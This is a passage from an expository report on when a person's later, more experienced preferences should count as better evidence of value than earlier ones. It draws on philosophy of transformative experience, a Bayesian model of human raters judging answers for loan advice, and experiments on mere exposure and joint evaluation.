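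Rosati also doubted that a fully informed adviser could exist. To fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, the adviser would have to change so completely between them that she would have no stable character from which to prefer either. Norlin answers that Rosati's argument shows only how hard such a person is to imagine. He adds that whether real people would care about their informed self's wishes is an empirical question.

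Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an informed self who converts to a religion, though the facts permit the conversion without requiring it. He now wants his earlier self to convert too, but it would still be unreasonable for the earlier self to do so. Shemmer therefore proposes that an adviser should give only advice he could justify, at least in principle, to someone the earlier self has reason to trust. This requirement separates learning from changes in taste fairly well. Lonnie-Plus could explain dehydration to any doctor, but the convert may only be able to say that things look different to him now.

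An adviser also has to allow for the differences between herself and the person she advises. In another of Shemmer's examples, she has developed a fine palate and wants expensive wine, but she knows her earlier self wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. Shemmer objects that she can make this adjustment only by relying on the ideas of pleasure and well-being that the theory was meant to explain. This circularity undermines the theory as a definition, but it isn't a problem for someone who only wants the adviser's testimony and can ask her directly what would have been good for her earlier self.

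In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. With full information, David would become a music fan and want his actual self to go. But the actual David may feel nothing when he hears music, and Zhuang finds it counterintuitive to say that going would be good for him. Whether he should go depends largely on how long he would take to develop a love of music. Railton counts a person's ability to acquire new tastes among the facts that determine his good. If David would come to enjoy the music during the festival, he probably should go. If he would first need ten years of lessons, the informed David's enthusiasm gives him little reason to go now.

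### Asking for less information

David Enoch raised a more basic doubt in 2005 by asking why we should correct desires at all if they make things good. Cleaning a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If its reading determined the time, any reading would be right. Enoch concluded that the natural reason for improving desires applies only if, as the evidential view holds, desires track a value independent of them.

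Sobel, despite his earlier attack on full information, replies that there is another reason to favor informed desires, which is that information lets a person's desire respond to what the option is really like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no wish to eat it and yet love it at the first bite. Careful ice-cream testers have the taster cleanse her palate between flavors for the same reason, and they can do so without believing that one flavor is best for her apart from what she likes. This is a good defense of correcting desires, though it doesn't show that anyone could correct them completely.

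Fumagalli argues that information and consistency come in degrees, and that how much of each a preference needs can vary with the person and the choice. On his account, a preference may count toward a person's welfare even if it is incompletely informed and partly inconsistent. He takes Sobel's and Rosati's objections to apply to accounts that require full information, not to his own. Norlin had similarly suggested in 1995 that Rosati might accept an account limited to what a person is capable of knowing.

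Beaulieu's 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the more demanding theory against Rosati by arguing that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. If the blunt woman already wishes she were kinder, the kinder adviser speaks for something she cares about. This argument applies only to people who already had such a wish.

Fumagalli's position fits the case of the loan rater, who can learn about a fee and remain much the same person. It helps less when someone can get the information only by becoming a person with different preferences.

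### Choosing to become a vampire

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) opens with a choice of this kind. You have one chance to become a vampire, and you can't go back. Your friends have all done it and love it. They say you can't understand what it's like to be a vampire until you become one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* separately discusses two ways that an experience of this sort changes people. In the epistemic change, they learn what the experience is like, which they could not have known beforehand. A first taste of Vegemite probably changes people only in this way. The personal change is in their core preferences and aims. This can happen without the epistemic change, as when a former smoker who already knows what smoking is like starts again and ends up with new priorities.

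Standard decision theory needs a value for every outcome, but a human seems unable to know what value to give life as a vampire. Paul's main real-life case is becoming a parent, and critics think people know more about that than she allows. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience. It seems rational to look because everyone who has looked reports enjoying it. Paul replies that a person who relies on such reports isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like for her, so the choice is not authentically hers.

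Sarah Moss gives a more practical reason to be cautious about other people's reports. Suppose half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't conclude that her chance is 50%, because she doesn't know which group she will be in.

The personal problem would remain even if you knew precisely how vampires feel. Every convert approves of the change, but the change produced the approval. If the bite makes people love the night whether or not a vampire's life is worth living, their approval is no evidence that it is, however many of them approve. Mill's test would still favor their judgment over yours, since they have been both human and vampire and you have only been human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay about informed advisers, makes the same point about heroin. He expects that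 as an addict he would think heroin a great idea, and he doesn't regard that as a reason to give it to him now.

Parents can tell us more about whether becoming a parent is good than vampires can about becoming a vampire, because some parents are disappointed. If a change doesn't guarantee that people will approve of it afterward, their approval can be evidence that it was good. You could also ask vampires for facts that a human can weigh, such as how often they are hungry and whether they still see their parents.

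### Giving future selves a vote

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, thinks decision theory can handle both problems. He handles the epistemic one by treating your future values as another thing you are uncertain about. You don't know how much you would like Vegemite, but you can use reports from people like you to assign probabilities to liking it a lot or a little. If 70% of a large sample from your population value parenthood highly, you might put your own chance of doing so at 70%. Paul worries that this alienates people from their choices. Pettigrew answers that you are using the respondents to learn about yourself rather than deferring to the majority, since you would drop the figure if you learned that they differ from you in every other respect.

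For the personal problem, he gives a person a separate "local" utility function for each time in her life, which measures how much she values outcomes at that time. The value she should use in deciding is a weighted sum,

$$u(o) = \beta_1\, lu_1(o) + \beta_2\, lu_2(o) + \dots + \beta_n\, lu_n(o)$$

where $o$ is an outcome, $lu_i(o)$ is the value she places on it at time $i$, and the weight $\beta_i$ is how much that self counts. Past selves can have weights too.

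Suppose a woman now rates adopting a child at 4 and not adopting at 6. If she adopts, her later self will rate that life at 9. If she doesn't, her later self will rate the childless life at 6. If her later self's ratings get a weight of $w$ and her present self's get $1-w$, adopting scores $4 + 5w$ and not adopting scores 6, so she should adopt if $w$ is above 0.4. If adopting instead has a 70% chance of leading to a rating of 9 and a 30% chance of leading to a 1, her later self's expected rating falls to 6.6, and the weight needed rises to about 0.77.

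The answer depends heavily on the weight given to each self, and Pettigrew leaves open how to set it. One could give more weight to selves who resemble the present one. A left-wing voter could then discount the right-wing views she may hold at sixty. But the woman deciding about adoption could also dismiss her future self as a parent merely because that self values family more than friends. Pettigrew considers this a kind of chauvinism. Asking which values she wants to have doesn't help much, since that preference may change too.

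Pettigrew's formula for making decisions when one's values will change also has an awkward result for someone choosing whether to become a vampire. If every year of life gets the same weight, the preferences of a vampire who lives for thousands of years will easily outweigh those of the human who made the choice. The result would be the same if the bite had only made people content with a wretched life, because the formula takes each self's ratings as given. Anyone who thinks those ratings can be mistaken needs some other reason to trust one self more than another.

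According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul has two further objections to Pettigrew's fuller account, published in 2019. It treats future selves like third parties when they are supposed to be oneself, and it assumes that the strength of preferences can be compared across selves, although a parent's rating of 9 may not mean the same as a childless person's. Pettigrew has proposed a way to match the scales, but philosophers still dispute whether any such method works.

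### The fox and the grapes

Vampires approve of what they have because getting it changed them, whereas Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) examines people who look down on what they can't get. In the fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides they were sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, meaning one that adjusts to the available options without the person noticing. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. Adaptive preferences are the reverse of the connoisseur's case, because they are shaped by a poorer set of options rather than a richer one.

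Elster supplied part of an argument for the view that people judge better when they have more to choose from. He argued that if someone wants to do a thing and is free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped the want. Similarly, a fox who can easily reach the grapes and still turns them down isn't rejecting them because he can't have them.

The ladder removes only one source of error, however. If the fox moves into a vineyard and a year of superb grapes puts him off the blackberries he used to love, he is in the connoisseur's position. We can't tell from the number of options he has whether he has become a better or worse judge of blackberries.

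Having an option is also different from having tried it. If the fox changes his mind as soon as someone brings the ladder, before eating any grapes, he has learned nothing about how they taste. His earlier opinion evidently depended on the grapes being out of reach, which is a good reason to distrust it. If he changes his mind only after eating some, he may have learned something. Elster also thought it mattered whether the change can be reversed. A fox who has learned that the grapes are sweet should still think so after the ladder is gone, but one whose preferences depend on what is available will soon call them sour again.

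A judgment that someone makes with more options deserves extra trust when there is reason to think that a lack of options distorted the earlier one. There is no such reason in the January rater's case, because she had both X and Y in front of her and freely picked X.

### Directing one's own change

Another approach looks at how the change came about. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that people's values really do change over a lifetime, whether by being replaced, added to or refined. A woman who once took honesty to mean not saying false things may later extend it to cover misleading people with true ones. Ammann compares Paul's transformative experiences with what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration, in which someone works toward a value she only partly grasps. A person might go to good restaurants for years to learn to enjoy haute cuisine, guiding the change throughout,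 whereas in Paul's vampire example a single bite brings the change about.

She then proposes that a change of values is legitimate to the degree that the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Three people might come to love jazz in different ways. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, suspects that he is missing something, and spends weeks listening until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley watches the jazz videos that a recommendation system keeps suggesting, and becomes obsessed. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, although they end up with the same taste. Finley's change falls somewhere in between, as does that of a rater who comes to like long answers because a developer kept showing them to her.

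Ammann offers this as a starting point, and it handles some cases badly. Becoming a parent is hard to reverse, yet few people would call the resulting change of values illegitimate. Directing a change also doesn't make the resulting judgment better. Someone may freely join a wine club and stop enjoying cheap wine, and a man hospitalized after an accident may learn a lot about illness against his will.

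Self-direction also doesn't settle what to do when an earlier and a later self want different things. Suppose the young Daniel saved for years to spend a summer walking in the Alps, and the older Daniel wants to spend the money on a saxophone. If a cult had given him his love of jazz, that would be a reason to side with the younger Daniel. But he directed every step of the change himself, and the same may be true of Derek Parfit's poet, who longed to write poetry when he was young and no longer cares to. When someone directs a change himself, its history gives no reason to favor either the earlier or the later preference. It would be more useful to know whether Daniel has learned something about long walks since he was saving for one.

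## How far a later preference should move an estimate of value

If the older Daniel has learned something about long walks, his preference is better evidence about them than the younger Daniel's. We still need to know how much better, and whether the younger Daniel's preference should count at all. On the evidential view, we have to combine two fallible measurements, and a small calculation shows what the answer depends on.

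### Two reports and a possible bias

This model is an illustration, and its numbers don't come from real data. Let $v$ be the true advantage of the richer option, which in the loan question is how much better Y is than X. Before hearing from the rater, the developer favors neither option and represents this with a normal distribution (a bell curve) for $v$, with mean 0 and variance 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a report with a larger error variance is less reliable.

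In January the rater reports $e$, which is $v$ plus an error of variance 4. In June she reports $l$, which is $v$ plus an error and an exposure bias. The June error has variance 1, because practice has made her more accurate. The bias is the effect of months of exposure to long answers on her judgment that is unrelated to $v$. The developer doesn't know the direction of the bias, so its mean is 0, and its variance $B$ reflects how large it might be. The errors, the bias and $v$ are all independent.

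Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, then gives each report a weight of one divided by its total variance. The developer's starting view has a weight of 1 and pulls the estimate toward 0:

$$\hat v = \frac{\frac{1}{4}\,e + \frac{1}{1+B}\,l}{1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{1+B}}$$

Suppose the early report is −1 and the late report is +1.

| $B$ | Weight of late report | Calculation | Estimate of $v$ | Chance that Y is better |
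|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (−0.25 + 1) / 2.25 | +0.33 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.25 | (−0.25 + 0.25) / 1.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.11 | (−0.25 + 0.11) / 1.36 | −0.10 | 45% |

When $B$ is 0, exposure has only made the rater more accurate, so her June report gets four times the weight of her January one and the estimate slightly favors Y. When $B$ is 3, the total variance of the June report is 4, the same as January's, because possible bias has added as much variance as practice removed. The two reports then cancel out. When $B$ is 8, the January report gets more than twice the weight of the June one, and the estimate slightly favors X.

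Even in the last case, the June report still changes the estimate, raising it from −0.20 (−0.25/1.25) with the January report alone to −0.10. Suspecting that a report is biased in an unknown direction is a reason to move the estimate less far toward it, but not to move the estimate away from it.

A bias of known size is easier to correct for. If the developer knew that months of long answers add exactly 1 point to everyone's rating of Y, they could subtract that point and treat the June report as a 0 with an error variance of 1. The estimate would then be −0.25/2.25, or −0.11.

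### When the later report replaces the earlier one

The January report keeps some weight in all these cases because its error is independent of June's. The later report should override it completely only when it already takes in everything the rater knew in January. In symbols,

$$p(v \mid e, l) = p(v \mid l)$$

so that once the developer has the late report, the early one adds nothing.

Suppose the rater remembers in June exactly what led her to pick X, gives it the right weight, and combines it with what she has learned since. Her late report can have the same error variance of 1 as before, but it now includes her January evidence. The developer should use only the late report and the starting view, which gives 1/(1 + 1), or +0.50. Adding the January report would count the same evidence twice and wrongly lower the estimate to +0.33.

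A good memory isn't enough if exposure may also have biased her. With a $B$ of 3 and the same perfect memory, both reports get a weight of 0.2 and the estimate goes back to 0. The January report is useful again because it predates the bias.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, describes a nearly ideal case for deferring to a later self. A friend who has the same initial beliefs and values as you gets extra information. The friend isn't allowed to share it but can advise you how to act. Surely you should follow the advice, and you should trust a future self in the same way if the only difference between you is that they have more information. The argument depends on shared values, so it doesn't apply to a June rater who has come to enjoy thoroughness for its own sake.

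Forgetting can also break the condition that the later preference draws on everything the earlier one did. By June, you may have learned how often a lender charges a fee but forgotten how a beginner reads a page of caveats. If the answer is for beginners, the preference you reported in January reflects relevant knowledge that the June one lacks.

A developer also should not assume that someone without first-hand experience knows nothing. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, points out that people who have never been mauled by a shark can rationally prefer not to be, because they know enough about pain and injury. In the model, a well-informed novice would have an early error variance nearer 1 than 4.

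### Noise and taste change

If the switch from X to Y was only noise, the June report deserves no extra weight for being later. The developer should average the two judgments, or weight them by reliability if, say, the rater was more tired on one of the days. Asking again and averaging the answers reduces the error. If a single judgment has an error variance of 4, the average of ten independent judgments has an error variance of 0.4.

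Averaging makes much less sense after a taste change. Suppose a man rates answers for his own use. In January the short answer serves him better, so $v$ is −1, and by June the long one does, so $v$ is +1. There is no single $v$ to estimate. The average of 0 describes him at neither time, and collecting more labels would only make the wrong number more precise. Someone who has to choose one answer for both periods needs weights like Pettigrew's, which express how much each self should count. The Bayesian model's weights can't fill this role because they express how accurate each report is, which doesn't determine whose interests matter more.

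When a rater judges for somebody else, there may still be one $v$ even though her own taste has changed, because whether Y would help a particular borrower doesn't depend on what she now enjoys. Her new taste is then another source of error in her report and belongs in $B$.

### What a person can foresee

A person who expects to learn more shouldn't expect the result to move her estimate in a known direction. If she does, she should already have adjusted the estimate. Bas van Fraassen formalized this idea in 1984 as the reflection principle, which *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) examines in detail. The principle requires a person's present credence in a claim, meaning how strongly she believes it on a scale from 0 to 1, to equal her expected future credence.

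The model satisfies the principle. After the January report the estimate is −0.20, so the developer should also expect a June report of −0.20. The June report could be +1 or, just as probably, −1.4. With no exposure bias, a report of +1 would move the estimate to +0.33, and a report of −1.4 would move it to −0.73. These two results average −0.20, the current estimate. The developer can be confident that the estimate will move but can't predict the direction.

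If the rater says in January that she will surely think better of Y by June, ordinary learning from a well-calibrated start cannot fully explain the change she expects. She may be underrating Y now, in which case she should raise her estimate without waiting. She may also expect her tastes to change or the intervening months to bias her.

Briggs discusses an example from Luc Bovens that shows how demanding the first possibility is. A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a breakthrough, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt such discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that if she is certain her later doubt will come from responding properly to true evidence, she should share that doubt now, even though it seems natural for her to stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives.

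If developers know that most new raters later come to distrust confident-sounding answers, and for good reasons, they should likewise give less weight to a new rater's preference for such answers.

Briggs limits the principle to people who are certain that they will update rationally and on true evidence, and few people are. Someone about to take a drug that makes its users 99% sure they can fly shouldn't already be 99% sure that she can. For less extreme cases, Briggs proposes that a person who expects a future credence of $r$ to overshoot the evidence by $D_r$ should treat it as grounds for a credence of $r - D_r$ now.

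In an example that Briggs takes from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that a magician called Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so eloquent that whatever he reports will fully convince you. If he reports heads, the chance of heads is 95%, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus half of the remaining 10%. Your future certainty will therefore be 5 points too high, and you should subtract the excess, as you would subtract a known exposure bias.

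Exposure to richer options often resembles another of Briggs's cases, a university whose professors all think people may choose what to believe. An agnostic expects that studying there would probably make her believe in God. The university might teach her to notice evidence she had been missing, or ruin her standards, or do some of both. She would predict the same change in each case, so she can't use the prediction to judge how far to trust her later self.

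### Reflection for desires

Arntzenius extends the principle from beliefs to desires. You can rationally foresee a change of taste. If you like bananas today and know that you will like oranges tomorrow, you can order an orange for tomorrow's lunch. The extended principle forbids ordering a banana for that lunch when you know that by morning you will want to swap it. Someone with desires like that might pay 10 cents today to change a future order from orange juice to coffee, then 10 cents tomorrow to change it back.

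Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that the principle fails for desires even when the later preference is reasonable and rests on no misleading evidence. Suppose a fourteen-year-old is considering having a child. She can foresee that she will love the child and reasonably be glad she had it. It still doesn't follow that she should want to conceive now, since if she waits, she will love a different child and be glad she waited.

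Harman explains that what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, and the girl doesn't yet love anyone who would make the later preference reasonable. In this report's terms, the attachment is a taste change, since she comes to care about someone new. Like the vampires' approval, her later gladness would come whichever choice was better, so it is weak evidence of which one was. This seriously limits the friend argument, because a later self can be sane, well informed and right to feel as she does, and her preference can still be poor evidence about the choice her earlier self faced.

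### Limits of the diagnostic

The reflection principle applies to best estimates, not to raw ratings. In the model, a January report of −1 predicts a June report of −0.20, because part of the −1 was probably error. If a developer selects the pairs with the most extreme January ratings, their June ratings will move back toward the middle even if nobody has learned anything or become biased.

Whether a predictable shift counts against earlier estimates also depends on who could predict it. A developer who knows about repayment fees can predict that novices will move toward Y once they learn about the fees. The novices can't predict this, so the shift doesn't show that their earlier estimates were miscalibrated. If a thousand raters learn about the fees, they will all move the same way, which looks like systematic drift, but they are all responding to the same information. Evidence of miscalibration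 would have to come from many unrelated questions.

Exposure can also do harm without causing a predictable drift. The exposure bias in the model has a mean of 0, so its direction is unpredictable however large $B$ is. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a test that can catch some of these cases. When people update rationally, their beliefs should move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls. Suppose someone is 50% sure that a lender charges a fee and, after some reading, is either 90% or 10% sure. The squared change in their belief is 0.16. Their uncertainty, measured as $p(1-p)$, also falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. Someone who swings between 30% and 70% every month moves by 0.16 each time but never becomes more certain.

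Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a nationally representative survey of people's wage expectations. Beliefs moved more than five times as much as the fall in uncertainty warranted. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain this, and people reacted more strongly to offers that were higher than they expected. So the test can show that something besides rational learning is affecting beliefs, but identifying it takes further evidence. The test also requires stated probabilities, which a rater who only clicks on X or Y doesn't provide.

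### Why choices alone cannot separate the causes

Suppose that between January and June, raters' average score for long answers over short ones rises by 0.5. The rise is a sum:

$$\text{average shift} = \text{taste change} + \text{June bias} - \text{January bias}$$

Raters may have undervalued long answers by 0.5 in January and since corrected the mistake. They may have been right in January and overvalue long answers by 0.5 now. Or they may have been right both times about what suited them, and changed what they care about. All three possibilities produce the same data, so a larger sample wouldn't show which is true. It also wouldn't show how reliable the raters are, because a June report with a total variance of 4 could come from a careless rater with no bias or a careful one whose $B$ is 3.

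The developer can settle that last question by repeating items. If the rater judges the same pair twice in one week, her bias is the same both times and cancels out when the developer subtracts one score from the other. The variance of the difference is twice the noise variance, so it would be about 8 for the careless rater and 2 for the careful one. The repeats should be far enough apart that she doesn't answer from memory. Repetition can't separate learning from bias, since both persist.

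Comparing exposed raters with an unexposed group isolates the effect of exposure, provided the developer assigned people to the groups at random. If the exposed raters shift by 0.5 and raters who worked on unrelated tasks instead shift by 0.2, exposure accounts for 0.3. That 0.3 could be either an improvement or a distortion.

**Experience in both orders** helps show whether habit explains a later preference. Half the raters could spend three months on short answers and then three on long ones, while the other half did the reverse. If each half ends up preferring whatever it saw last, habit is the likely cause. If both halves end up preferring long answers, the most recent exposure can't be the whole explanation. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) prints emails in which the psychologist described a small case of this kind. People imagine arriving at a theater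 having lost either their ticket or the same amount of cash, and say whether they would buy a ticket. Those who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then switched to yes after considering the lost cash. Those who considered the lost cash first said yes to both. Kahneman concluded that people regard the answer about cash as closer to what they really want. He called the observation informal, so it is better as an illustration of the method than as a finding.

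A rater's stated reason for switching can be evidence of learning if it includes a claim that can be checked. If the June rater says she switched because lenders charge fees, the developer can verify that they do and test whether raters shown only the note about fees switch too. People can invent reasons afterward, so a plausible explanation should count for little until it passes checks like these.

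The most direct remedy is an independent measure of outcomes, which could test the raters' verdicts as the key found in the cask tested those of Hume's wine tasters. The developer could find out which borrowers paid an unexpected fee after following each answer, and check whether the January or the June verdicts predicted this better. No outcome measure covers everything, though. Money saved leaves out reading time, and for a pure matter of taste there may be nothing to measure except what people say they enjoy.

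### Discovered and constructed preferences

All this assumes that the reports are about something stable. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have coherent underlying preferences but unfamiliar tasks can hide them. On this view, with enough practice and enough at stake, people find out what they prefer and choose accordingly. If Plott is right, the June rater may have preferred Y all along, and her January choice reflected that preference poorly.

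In *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001) noted that the discovered preference hypothesis appears to protect the standard theory of choice under risk from contrary experiments. A defender can always say that the subjects needed more practice, much as Mill could always say that a dissenting judge had lost the capacity for higher pleasures. The hypothesis is testable only if someone says in advance how much practice is enough. In experiments by Sugden and his colleagues, violations of the theory often persisted despite repeated, paid experience.

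The rival view is that people construct many preferences as they choose, from whatever the question brings to mind. Kahneman, replying to Plott in 1996, objected to treating rational choices as natural and using psychology only to explain mistakes. He compared this to a theory of vision that explains only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. A rater who uses length as a cue to quality may be in a similar position. The cue helps her while longer answers contain more useful checks, but misleads her once a model starts to pad its answers.

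Kahneman still thought that people often know which of their conflicting answers better expresses their "true self". But he also described people as "dumbfounded" when they see that they chose differently between the same two health programs depending on whether the description counted lives saved or lives lost. They can't say which answer is really theirs. Sugden doubts that the idea of a true self is sound at all.

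The dispute matters less for loan advice than it may seem. The model requires a true advantage $v$, which on the evidential view can exist without a hidden preference behind it. A borrower who doesn't hear about the fee will pay it, even if the rater formed her preference on the spot. But if the only question is whether someone prefers short answers to long ones, and his reply depends on which he read last, he may have no settled preference for either report to measure.

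## Laboratory experiments on exposure, comparison and reflection

Experimenters can control what people see, how often and in what order, which makes it easier to find out why a preference changed. Some of the simplest experiments use things that people can learn almost nothing about, such as polygons and nonsense words. People come to like even these more as they see them more often.

### Familiar paintings

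People tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, which Robert Zajonc described in 1968. It can occur even when people don't remember having seen the thing before. A person who sees a polygon for the tenth time has discovered nothing that makes it worth liking, so her increased liking is poor evidence of its merit.

In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure*, Cutting (2003) asked whether the same effect helps keep famous paintings famous. He paired each of 66 works once owned by the painter Caillebotte with another work by the artist who made it, similar in subject and from about the same period. Over 20 months, he and an assistant counted 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in Cornell University's libraries. The rarest picture appeared twice, and Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette* appeared 282 times.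 Cutting used these counts to estimate how likely an ordinary person was to have seen each picture.

When 166 undergraduates saw the pairs side by side, they preferred the more often reproduced picture 59% of the time, although they recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures. Students who had taken art history showed the same preference as those who had not. Sixty-three children aged six to nine chose the more often reproduced picture 51% of the time, no better than chance.

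Cutting concluded that the adults' preferences came from years of exposure that the children lacked. Several colleagues suggested instead that the adults could see which picture was better. If publishers could see it too, they would have reproduced the better pictures more often. The children's results don't show which explanation is right, because six-year-olds may also be too inexperienced to judge paintings, and Mill would not have counted them as competent judges.

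Cutting therefore changed students' exposure to the pictures himself. At the start of 21 lectures in a perception course, he showed a few of the pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, students could see the less reproduced picture of each pair four times and the more reproduced one once. At the next lecture, 116 students chose between the pictures in 51 pairs. They preferred the more reproduced picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% in an earlier class that had not seen the slides.

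The two classes took the course two years apart, and Cutting had not randomly assigned students to them. But a class in the year between, which had not seen the slides either, made choices much like those of the first class, so students' tastes are unlikely to have shifted by themselves.

Three extra showings of a picture were apparently enough to cancel the advantage of the more famous one. Students probably learned little about a painting's quality in six seconds, so this looks like the exposure bias in the model of the two reports. The result also rules out the idea that students were judging only quality. They may still have judged quality to some extent, with familiarity raising or lowering their judgments. Cutting accepts this possibility but thinks exposure alone explains his results.

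### Bad paintings

Every picture in Cutting's study was by a major artist. If familiarity increases liking regardless of a picture's quality, it should also increase liking for bad paintings. According to the University of Leeds's *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, researchers there tested this because they doubted Cutting's conclusion. Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan, Margaret Moore and Matthew Kieran published the results in 2013 as "Mere Exposure to Bad Art".

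*Do We Learn to Love Bad Art?* (2013) describes an experiment in which students saw slides of paintings, some more often than others, and later rated how much they liked each one. The researchers chose the Victorian painter John Everett Millais as their good artist and Thomas Kinkade as their bad one. Improbable Research's *"Mere Exposure to Bad Art" and The Museum of Bad Art* (2013) quotes the researchers' result: "mere exposure to bad art makes people like it less."

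One explanation is that repeated viewing reveals quality. A student may find a Kinkade painting of a cottage charming at first and notice only on the fifth viewing that there is nothing more to find in it. The student would then have learned something about the painting, and the later, lower rating would be the better one. The result also counts against the view that familiarity always increases liking.

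The Kinkade experiment does not show that the students were discovering quality, however. Cutting mentions a 1972 experiment by Philip Brickman and colleagues in which the effect of exposure on liking for abstract paintings depended on people's first reaction, so repetition may amplify whatever a person felt at the start. If the students were already inclined to dislike Kinkade, perhaps because they knew that educated people look down on him, seeing more of his work could have strengthened that dislike without teaching them anything. And with only one painter on each side, any difference between the two could be responsible, such as color, subject, or how soon a pleasant style becomes tiring.

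The researchers also had to decide which paintings were bad. In a blog post, Meskin, Moore and colleagues describe considering Armen Eloyan, whose paintings seem crude and careless, for a follow-up experiment. After a while they liked the paintings more, so they dropped Eloyan, reasoning that they would have come to like bad paintings less. The post is lighthearted, but choosing paintings this way would guarantee the result. Mill similarly disqualifies any judge who goes back to the lower pleasure.

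A better test would use works by dozens of painters, have critics grade them beforehand, and compare good and bad paintings that students liked equally at first sight. If liking rose for the good ones and fell for the bad ones, exposure would be doing something more useful than making the paintings familiar. Even so, this result would show only that students were moving toward the critics' opinion, which is evidence of quality to the extent that the critics are right.

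### Judging options side by side

A person's preference can also reverse without repetition, depending on whether she sees the options separately or together. In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a secondhand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some people saw only one, while others saw both.

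| Dictionary | Average offer when seen alone | Average offer when seen with the other |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Hsee's explanation was that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Once people see both dictionaries, they realize that one has twice as many entries, and the cover seems less important. Their preference changes because they have learned something, so a buyer who wants to look things up has good reason to trust the preference she forms after comparing the dictionaries.

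Hsee (1998) found a starker case with dinnerware. People who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces offered about $33 for it. People who saw only a set of 40 pieces offered about $23 because nine pieces were broken, even though the set contained all 24 pieces of the smaller one plus seven more intact pieces. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one. The lower offers for the larger set were therefore a mistake rather than a difference in taste, unless people disliked having to throw away the broken pieces.

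The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) that neither separate nor joint evaluation is always the better guide. Someone who sees only one option may lack the information to judge an important feature, while seeing two may lead someone to attach great importance to a difference only because the comparison makes it noticeable. For example, a buyer comparing two televisions in a shop may pay $300 more for the slightly sharper one. At home she will watch only that television, and may never notice how sharp it is. Sellers can take advantage of this by choosing which products to display together.

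Hsee and Jiao Zhang reported evidence of this problem in 2004. They asked some people to predict how they would feel after reading 10 or 25 positive or negative words. These people considered all the lists together and expected the longer lists to affect them more. Other people each read one list. Their mood depended on whether the words were positive or negative, but the length of the list made little difference.

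The reversal alone therefore doesn't show which preference to trust. That depends on whether the feature that stands out in the comparison will matter when a person uses the option. A buyer can check this for the dictionaries by counting how often each lacks a word she needs, and for the televisions by asking owners how satisfied they are without a second screen for comparison.

The same check applies to the loan answers. A rater sees X and Y together, but a borrower usually reads only one of them. If Y includes a fee that X leaves out, seeing both helps the rater notice an omission that could cost the borrower money. If Y is only a little more polished, the rater may, because of the comparison, reward a difference that no borrower would notice.

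### Practice

Plott's discovered preference hypothesis predicts that people will choose more consistently as they gain experience. Experimenters usually test it with lotteries, because expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, defines precisely which choices are consistent. The theory requires a person to multiply the value she places on each outcome by its probability, add the results, and pick the lottery with the highest total.

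Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, review experiments in which people faced the same choices over several rounds. Later choices generally fit the theory better than earlier ones. But in some experiments they improved only if people saw how their lotteries turned out, and substantial violations typically remained at the end. In one experiment, by Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman, people made 25 choices twice and could then revise some of them. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement with the theory, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.76.

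These results only partly support Plott. Practice removes some errors, and seeing the outcomes can matter more than answering the questions again. The remaining violations might disappear with further practice, or people may have no hidden, consistent preference to discover. Agreement with the theory also doesn't measure whether people chose lotteries that were good for them, since someone who consistently takes far too many risks can score a perfect 1.

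### Correcting a choice or giving up a principle

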